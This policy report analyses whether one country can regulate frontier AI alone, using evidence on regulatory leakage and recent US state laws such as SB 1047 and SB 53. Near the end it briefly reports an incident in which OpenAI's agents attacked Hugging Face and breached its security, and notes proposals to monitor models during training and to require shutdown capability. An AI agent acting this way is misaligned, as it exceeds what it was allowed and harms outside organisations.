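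After the Act, the average number of foreign listings each month fell on the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, but rose by nearly 775% on AIM, London's less strictly regulated market for small companies. The Act may not explain all of this shift, because AIM was also becoming more popular with British companies and the kinds of company seeking a foreign listing had changed.

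Piotroski and Srinivasan allowed for this with a statistical model of 1,021 listings. It predicted each company's choice from its size, profits, industry and home country and from conditions on the exchanges. They also included the number of domestic companies joining each exchange, to capture AIM's general popularity. Finally, they included the number of foreign companies raising money in the United States by routes that the Act did not cover, because a drop in that number would suggest that the country had become less attractive for other reasons. Any change after 2002 that these factors did not explain could be due to the Act.

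| Companies choosing between | Change in the likelihood of a US listing after the Act |
|---|---|
| Any American and any London exchange | About 16% lower |
| The New York Stock Exchange and London | No significant change |
| Nasdaq and London's Main Market | About 1% higher |
| Nasdaq and AIM | About 28% lower |

The law seems to have deterred small companies but hardly affected large ones. Fixed compliance costs would produce this pattern. The companies that the model predicted would list in New York but that went to London were smaller and less profitable than those that did list in New York, and about 80% of the London group chose AIM.

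A few companies did the opposite. The model expected them to list in London, but they chose the United States after the Act had made its rules stricter. Nearly all came from emerging markets. Investors may distrust a company from a country with weak courts, and it can reassure them by submitting to strict American rules, which lowers its cost of raising money. The companies that avoided New York were worth $36.5 billion in total, and those that unexpectedly came were worth $24.6 billion:

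net loss to New York = 36.5 − 24.6 = $11.9 billion

Strict AI rules could attract some developers for the same reason. A little-known developer might want to pass a respected country's tests because banks and hospitals would then be more willing to buy its model.

Small American companies reacted like small foreign ones. Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, compared how often private buyers took over publicly traded American companies before and after the Act, using foreign companies, which the Act did not cover, as a control group. Their results suggest that the Act drove small firms out of the public market in the year after it passed, which let those firms escape the rule without going abroad.

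Neither study can completely separate the Act's effects from those of other events at the time. Enron's collapse may have changed how companies saw American markets, and the European Union adopted common accounting standards that made London more convenient for European companies. Piotroski and Srinivasan also acknowledge that they could not count companies that gave up on a foreign listing or went to a third country, so the Act may have deterred more companies than they found.

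They also mention a survey of 80 companies that had listed in London. Of those that had considered the United States, 90% said the Act made London more attractive. Yet large companies' choice between London and New York did not measurably change. A company can sincerely dislike a rule and still decide it is worth accepting, so complaints from AI developers are weak evidence that they will leave.

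The leading AI developers resemble the large companies in this research much more than the small ones. Half of the companies for which Piotroski and Srinivasan had data had a market value below $219 million, while California's fuller disclosure duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Leaving is also harder for an AI developer, because it cannot escape California's law without giving up its customers there, whereas a company that lists its shares in London can keep its factories, staff and American customers.

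The comparison is also weaker because Piotroski and Srinivasan describe the average behaviour of about a thousand companies, whereas only a few developers are at the frontier. If one of them left because its founder was angry about a rule, the industry would change a lot, and no average could have predicted it.

### A limit on quantity: bank lending in London

Capital requirements for banks are closer to a capability limit because they restrict how much a bank can lend. A regulator sets a minimum ratio of a bank's capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money, to its loans, with riskier loans counting for more. If the required ratio rises from 11% to 12%, a bank with £11 million in capital can hold at most about £92 million in risk-weighted loans, down from £100 million.

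most it can lend at 11% = £11 million ÷ 11% = £100 million

most it can lend at 12% = £11 million ÷ 12% ≈ £92 million

The bank could also raise more capital, but this is expensive. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) found that British banks responded mainly by lending less.

Britain was unusually well suited to such a study between 1998 and 2007. The Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks, set each bank its own minimum capital requirement, from 8% to 23%, and changed it over time. It based these decisions largely on how a bank was organised and run rather than on its latest financial results, so a change in a bank's requirement was unlikely to be just a reaction to a change in its lending.

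The requirements covered 104 banks, including British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not 173 branches of foreign banks operating in Britain. A subsidiary is a separate British company, while a branch is legally part of the foreign bank and follows its home country's rules. Those countries typically required 8%, compared with an average of about 11% for the banks under British rules.

The researchers matched each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. They then looked at what the branch did when higher requirements forced those banks to lend less. For every 1% by which the regulated banks' lending growth fell, the branch's lending growth rose by about 3%. The average branch was much smaller, lending £0.63 billion a quarter against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches:

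leakage rate ≈ 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 33%

In the researchers' six versions of the analysis, the effect on branches ranged from 2.7% to 3.3%, which implies a leakage rate between 30% and 36%. They describe this as a probable lower bound, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. But they think branches accounted for most of the leakage, since lenders usually need local knowledge of their borrowers.

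Leakage was substantial, but on this estimate about two-thirds of the reduction in lending remained, so the regulator still got most of what it wanted. The 33% leakage rate is not comparable with the 28% for Nasdaq and AIM, which is a fall in the likelihood of choosing one exchange over another.

This leakage didn't require any bank to relocate, because the branches were already in Britain and lending to the same industries, so they could expand as soon as their competitors cut back. The extra lending came from these branches, which were under the lighter rule. Aiyar and colleagues found no sign that regulated banks lent more when another regulated bank's requirement went up.

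An AI rule would create the same situation if it limited domestic developers but let foreign ones keep selling to the same customers. Foreign developers could respond faster than branches in one respect, because they can serve distant customers without knowing the local economy. But a developer whose models are a year behind would need to train a new one to match the best, whereas a branch can make a larger loan next month. Leakage from a capability limit may therefore start low and rise as foreign models catch up.

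A pause would also be a much larger change than the British regulator's adjustments to requirements, which were usually small and left banks able to go on lending. It would stop a whole category of work, so the 33% figure is not a reliable forecast for AI.

Bank regulators have since found a partial remedy. When a country raises the extra capital requirement that international rules reserve for booms, regulators in other countries apply the increase to their own banks' lending there, which removes much of the branches' advantage. This requires foreign regulators to cooperate, so one country could not enforce an AI version alone.

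### Factories, data centres and laboratories

Experience with carbon pricing is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of leakage. Economic models have long predicted leakage, including one that Felder and Rutherford published in 1993. But economists who later studied factories covered by the EU's carbon market have mostly found little sign that it pushed production abroad. This may be partly because many factories received free permits. A government could similarly soften a compute cap by giving away permits for training. It could not soften a pause this way, because any work it allowed would defeat the purpose.

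Singapore's limits on data centres are a closer comparison for the physical side of AI. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and it began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Data centre developers have since built many in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. They could expand there without dismantling anything in Singapore, like the company in the earlier example that puts its new chips abroad.

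Some of those data centres would have gone to Johor anyway, because demand was growing across the region and Johor had cheaper land and power. The comparison with frontier AI also depends on which country makes the rule. Singapore had no power over what Malaysia could import, but if the United States restricted data centres at home, it could also block exports of the most advanced chips to a neighbouring country.

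Researchers can also get around a limit without leaving the country. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use other money, and in 2004 California's voters approved a state fund for such research. A ban on federal funding would matter even less to frontier AI developers, who rely mainly on investors and customers. But the example shows that limiting one source of support can shift research to another, much as a cap on training compute could lead developers to use more compute at run time instead.

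### What would make AI developers move?

Movement depends partly on what a company gives up by leaving. The table compares three of these cases with two possible AI rules.

| Rule | What can move | Substitute outside the rule | Customers lost by moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | A share listing | London's stock exchanges | None |
| British capital requirements | Lending | Foreign branches already in Britain | None, because branches served the same borrowers |
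| Singapore's pause on data centres | New construction | Johor | Few, because Johor is so close |
| AI disclosure duty for every model on sale | A headquarters, but the duty still applies | Models from developers below the threshold | Everyone in the country |
| Compute cap on domestic data centres only | Training runs | Data centres abroad | None, unless the law also bars models trained there |

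The disclosure duty is the only rule in the table that a company cannot escape without losing most of its customers in the country. Under the compute cap, a developer could train abroad and still sell the finished model at home, so it would have a reason to move and no commercial reason to stay.

Disclosure duties and compute caps also put pressure on different companies. The companies that left after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were small, and an AI disclosure law can exempt small developers because they seldom build the most dangerous models. A compute cap most restricts the largest developers, which have the most to gain from moving, can best afford to move, and matter most for safety.

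Suppose it would cost a large developer $2 billion to move its training abroad. The full disclosure and testing duties in the earlier example cost $26 million a year, while a strict cap might waste a quarter of the developer's $25 billion annual training budget, or $6.25 billion.

time to recover the cost, disclosure = $2 billion ÷ $26 million a year ≈ 77 years

time to recover the cost, strict cap = $2 billion ÷ $6.25 billion a year ≈ 4 months

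The first calculation overstates the benefit of moving, because a developer that kept its customers would still owe the disclosure duties. The cost of moving is invented, but changing it would change both payback times in the same proportion, so the first would still be about 240 times as long as the second. A country that wants a strict cap therefore needs either a law that still applies to its companies when they move abroad or the kind of power over chips and banking that Redwood describes.

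The length of a limit also affects whether developers move abroad. A 90-day pause would end long before a developer could build a large data centre in another country, so the developer could escape it quickly only by renting an existing one. Few providers have enough spare chips for a frontier training run at short notice. A cap with no end date, or a pause announced two years in advance, would give developers time to build abroad.

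## Which rules can one country adopt alone?

Governments that regulate frontier AI have mostly chosen light rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six American state bills with the EU's Code of Practice and two voluntary frameworks, up to June 2026. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. The most demanding state bills failed, and those that became law mostly codified existing company practice. The main exception to light regulation is China's registration system, which can work like a licence.

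No country appears to have enacted a compute cap. In the laws that CSIS compares, compute thresholds only determine which developers have duties. The closest proposal is the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison. The ceiling is low enough that about 18 models were already above it in May 2026, by CSIS's count, which uses Epoch AI's estimates. Both versions of the bill are still in committee.

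### What California dropped

California came closest to a stricter law with State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the official summary reproduced by the legislation tracker LegiPlex. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists most of the other requirements that SB 53 left out.

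| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety procedures in place | No requirement |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes its report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outside assessors |
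| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Owners of computing clusters | Must know who their customers are | No duties |
| Penalties | A percentage of the cost of the computing | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk themselves and needed no state approval, so the bill was not a licensing scheme. It still went much further than the EU's AI Act. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

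### Why did the light rules pass?

One possible reason is that the enacted laws require little that large developers were not already doing, which gave those companies less reason to fight. But a bill that requires little can also fail. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). And Illinois passed a law that requires annual audits, which will cost developers more than anything in California's law.

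Industry resistance better explains why individual clauses were dropped. New York's bill originally required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. SB 53 gained a similar clause in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by technology companies. The shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it.

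However, companies change their minds. OpenAI called for licences in 2023, and in 2026 it endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits. Resistance is also hard to separate from cost, since companies fight hardest against the clauses that would cost them most.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which suggests that it did not doubt the need for strict rules. Politicians outside the legislature were less convinced. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill. In the part of the veto message that CSIS quotes, Newsom objected that a law covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous. He was disputing which models the bill covered,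 and he later commissioned the expert report that shaped SB 53.

Doubt about the danger better explains Washington's inaction. The administration has opposed most regulation of AI, but after Anthropic announced in April 2026 what Mythos could do, it briefly considered reviewing models before release. If doubt was the main obstacle, the incidents of 2026 should lead to stricter laws in 2027, and several stricter bills are ready. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a plan by Representative Ted Lieu to bring back the shutdown requirement at federal level. Wiener has also won a seat in Congress. But the president can veto what the new majorities pass, so a lack of stricter laws in 2027 would not prove that legislators still doubt the danger.

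There is little sign that leakage influenced these decisions. Newsom's quoted objection did not mention companies leaving, and the White House opposes state laws mainly because it wants to stay ahead of China, which is a concern about relative position rather than leakage. The enacted laws are therefore good evidence of what can pass, but not of which rules a country could adopt alone without too much leakage.

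### Do the rules that leak least protect least?

They often do, because a rule that hardly restrains developers gives them little to escape. Leakage therefore has to be set against what the rule achieves at home:

net protection = reduction at home × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose a strict rule cuts risky activity at home by 50 units and 40% of the cut activity reappears abroad, while a light rule cuts it by 5 units and none reappears.

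strict rule = 50 × (1 − 0.4) = 30 units

light rule = 5 × (1 − 0) = 5 units

The strict rule gives six times as much net protection as the light rule, despite leaking much more. Its leakage rate would have to exceed 90% before the light rule did better. The strict rule's advantage shrinks if the activity that moves becomes more dangerous. If each of the 20 units that appear abroad carried twice the risk of a unit at home, perhaps because the new site had poor security, the strict rule's net protection would fall to 50 − 40 = 10 units.

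A rule's expected protection also depends on its chance of becoming law. If the strict rule had a 10% chance of passing and the light one an 80% chance, the strict rule would offer 3 units of expected protection and the light one 4. The strict rule would need a chance of more than about 13% to offer more than the light one. This is a reasonable defence of Wiener's decision to write a lighter bill after the veto, although he now says that Newsom should have signed the original.

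The formula also leaves out what a country gives up. Suppose the strict rule is a pause that uses up three months of lead, and the light rule is a disclosure and testing duty that uses up 1.4 days. The light rule then provides about 107 units of protection per month of lead lost, and the strict rule provides 10. But a country can adopt the same disclosure duty only once, for a total of 5 units. If it wants more protection, it has to add something stricter and give up more lead. It can also adopt both rules, so the light rule counts against the strict one only if legislators treat it as a substitute.

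### Does disclosure change anything?

The 5 units in this example are a guess, and much of the disagreement about disclosure is over whether the true figure is close to zero. Fortune quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that SB 53 sets a very low floor because developers choose their own safety plans and may change them.

Companies' voluntary practice was uneven before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. If still only three do so in a later index, the law will have done little to increase testing.

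Disclosure is useful because it gives a government evidence before it commits itself to a rule. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The evidence from disclosure could be worth more than its direct effect on developers. If the reports raised the chance of a later, well-aimed rule that provides 30 units of protection by 20 percentage points, they would add 6 expected units.

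Published reports also help countries that had no part in the law. A government in Nairobi or Oslo can read a developer's risk assessment as easily as one in Sacramento can. Leakage makes a capability limit less valuable to the rest of the world, while disclosure benefits other countries at no extra cost. Other legislatures also learned from California's law itself, which New York and Illinois used as a model.

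In 2026, new information changed decisions several times. Anthropic's account of Mythos led the White House to consider a review process. A private report from Amazon's researchers led the Commerce Department to suspend Fable 5. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and California sued. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then wanted a stricter version of a law it had once opposed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

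However, this information came from OpenAI and outside investigators, not from a report that a frontier AI law required. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. IFP says New York's law would not have required a report either. SB 1047 might not have required one, since it defined critical harm mainly as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Its audits and safety procedures might have revealed the weak containment earlier, but that is speculation.

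The clearest public effect of the disclosure rules themselves is a small one. OpenAI clarified the wording of its framework after the Midas Project complained. Confidential reports may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027, and the first should show at least how many reports the office received.

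The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a broader reporting duty more than the existing one. Governments and companies acted on what they learned, but they learned it because a victim noticed an attack or a company volunteered the information. A duty that covered the attack on Hugging Face would have required almost no extra work from OpenAI, because it published a full technical report anyway.

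### The leader, the large market and the small country

A strict rule works better when more of the world's risky activity takes place in the country that adopts it. The next table shows the effect of a compute cap that halves domestic activity in each of three hypothetical countries, in a world with 100 units of risky activity. Leakage rates are higher for countries with a smaller share of that activity, because developers and their parent companies can more easily do the work elsewhere.

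| Country | Activity at home | Cut at home | Leakage rate | Net fall worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with firms and chips | 60 | 30 | 40% | 18 |
| Large market without leading developers | 10 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| Small or middle power | 2 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |

The leader's cap removes 180 times as much activity as the small country's, mostly because it covers more activity. Even with no leakage, the small country's cap would remove only 1 unit.

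The United States is the only country that clearly fits the first row. It can keep its companies from leaving and slow rivals who copy them, so it could adopt any of the rules, though their drawbacks differ greatly. IFP thinks the United States could enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action, but warns that this might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that limits adopted by the United States alone can gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement might gain several years or even decades.

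The European Union fits the second row. It has little frontier training to cap, and a cap would mainly hold back European companies trying to catch up. But foreign developers want its customers, so it can require reports and tests from them with little risk that they will leave. It also has less need to persuade other governments, because its power over a company that sells there does not depend on anybody copying its laws. Some people expect the EU's rules to spread through the "Brussels Effect", but CSIS doubts that this explains why American and European rules look alike. It points out that the same companies and experts advised legislators in several places, and that the compute threshold in most American bills comes from an order by President Biden.

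A European licence requirement for releasing models would be harder to justify. It could keep a faulty model out of European hospitals and banks. But it would do much less against an attacker in another region who already had access to the model, and European defenders would have to work without it. The EU's cybersecurity agency faced a similar loss in June 2026, when the American order cut off its access to Anthropic's models.

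*From Turing to Tomorrow*, the best account for smaller countries, doubts that very strict British rules would do much for global safety, partly for economic reasons. It predicts that most of the gains from AI will go to the people and businesses that use it, because competition keeps developers' prices down. If so, a country in Britain's position would lose more if it could not use a model than if a laboratory moved away.

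The study also finds that companies are likely to withdraw when Britain asks for something they do not already do elsewhere. A small country can therefore, with very little risk, require a copy of the report that a developer wrote for California or Brussels. It could also require notice of serious incidents on its own territory, which Ziosi expects many governments to want. If it imposed its own 90-day wait before release, a developer could still launch everywhere else on time. Residents would get the model later but face the same danger from its use abroad.

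Industry groups make a similar argument about American states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes the head of a technology trade association who expects some services, especially those run by smaller businesses, to leave states where complying becomes too difficult. This is plausible for a small company facing an unusual rule, but much less so for a leading developer asked to send an existing document to one more recipient.

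Small countries may still have good reason to adopt rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI, and argues that if Britain does nothing, it will have few tools to protect its citizens. Britain is unusual among middle powers because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models by agreement with their developers, which gives the government information without a law that might prompt a company to leave.

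| Rule | Leader with firms and chips | Large market | Small or middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap if it accepts reports written for others |
| Testing duty | Cheap if testers have a deadline | Cheap if testers have a deadline | Cheap by agreement, risky as a condition of sale |
| Licence to release | Costs sales but little lead | Costs users time and protects mainly at home | Costs users access for little protection |
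| Compute cap or waiting period | Costly, but can reduce the world's risk | Nearly futile, and holds back its own developers | Futile |
| Pause | Very costly, and useful only for a limited time | Nearly futile | Futile |

"Futile" here means failing to reduce the risk to the world as a whole. A small country may still want to stop a reckless project on its own soil, and a cap would do that even if the project continued abroad.

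### Limits that relax or expire

A leading country can limit what it loses under a strict rule by deciding in advance when to loosen it. The AI Futures Project suggests capping risk at the level the United States could achieve alone, then relaxing the cap if China accelerates and matching China if it adopts similar rules. This gives China a reason to follow, since it can expect the United States to slow down in return.

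Since the government cannot measure its lead exactly, it has to leave a margin:

lead at which to relax = smallest acceptable lead + error in the estimate + lead lost before anyone notices

If the error and the delay are each two months, the government must relax the limit when its measured lead falls to six months. A country that starts eight months ahead and loses one month of lead for each month it pauses can therefore pause for only two months. If better intelligence cut both the error and the delay to one month, the country could pause for four months. IFP wants American agencies to gather more information about Chinese laboratories, companies and chips, partly to provide this kind of warning.

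A conditional limit also gives people reasons to mislead the government. Companies under the limit would gain from exaggerating Chinese progress, and a Chinese laboratory that wanted the limit to continue would gain from hiding its best model.

An expiry date is simpler, because the government does not have to measure anything. It caps the loss and leaves developers too little time to build abroad. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has no expiry date. It would end once a federal review process was working, so a slow agency or a shortage of funds could prolong it for years. With a fixed date, however, companies may wait for the limit to end or prepare work to resume that day. There is little reason for disclosure duties to expire, because they barely reduce a country's lead and several years of comparable reports are more useful than one.

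How long a cap on compute should last is also a matter of judgement, because AI changes so fast. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill, opposes a proposal to block state AI laws for three years. Keith quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The same objection applies to a three-year cap on compute.

### Thresholds that spare small firms

Revenue thresholds already spare small developers most of the cost of disclosure, but they may miss the small, dangerous models that worried Newsom.

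CSIS describes several ways to spare small firms without exempting every cheap model. A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute, but only if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. A start-up with one inexpensive model would be exempt, while a large laboratory could not avoid the law by making its final training run cheap. In the EU, the AI Office can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General propose rules for smaller developers, but only the legislature could have applied them. The EU's method is faster, but California's abandoned one would have better protected companies from arbitrary decisions.

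### Preparing for a limit without imposing it

A country can also build the means to limit AI and leave them unused until it needs them. IFP makes the fullest proposal of this kind, and sets five conditions for any measure adopted now. It should:

- aim only at AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- be cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if the feared risks never appear
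- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse

The condition about cautious countries rules out most capability limits adopted by one country alone. IFP proposes 23 measures that it thinks pass all five tests. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, at least $84 million a year. That is about 0.3% of a $25 billion training budget, and taxpayers would pay it, so it would not reduce the country's lead.

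The centre would also write guidelines that spell out IFP's conditional limits, including plans for keeping companies in business while they move researchers and chips to safer work. IFP does not claim that conditions already justify using the guidelines.

Other measures would develop ways to verify how data centres use their chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on this. They warn that without such tools, governments that want to limit just the most dangerous research may find they can verify only a complete pause. IFP wants smaller countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification and on guidelines for automated research, which would do more to reduce global risk than capping the little training they host.

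The AI Futures Project wants mild pilots, which would go further than planning because they reveal problems that a plan does not. The project also believes that the US government could order a pause today with almost no preparation. If so, preparation matters most for selective limits, such as rules on shares of compute, and less for a pause.

Congress is considering a legal version of the same idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. This power would not burden developers until a Secretary used it, but after the Fable 5 order they have reason to worry about how it would be used. The bill may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that one of the bill's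 sponsors is adding disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps to build its successors, and would let stricter state laws stand.

Preparation protects people only if a government acts on it, and the government may act too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a dangerous milestone, it may have passed worse ones. Under IFP's plan, crossing a threshold would lead officials to consider a response, but they could decide to do nothing. An automatic limit would avoid that, but a faulty test could trigger it and shrink the country's lead by months. A law could reduce both risks by starting a 30-day limit automatically and letting it lapse unless officials published their reasons for extending it.
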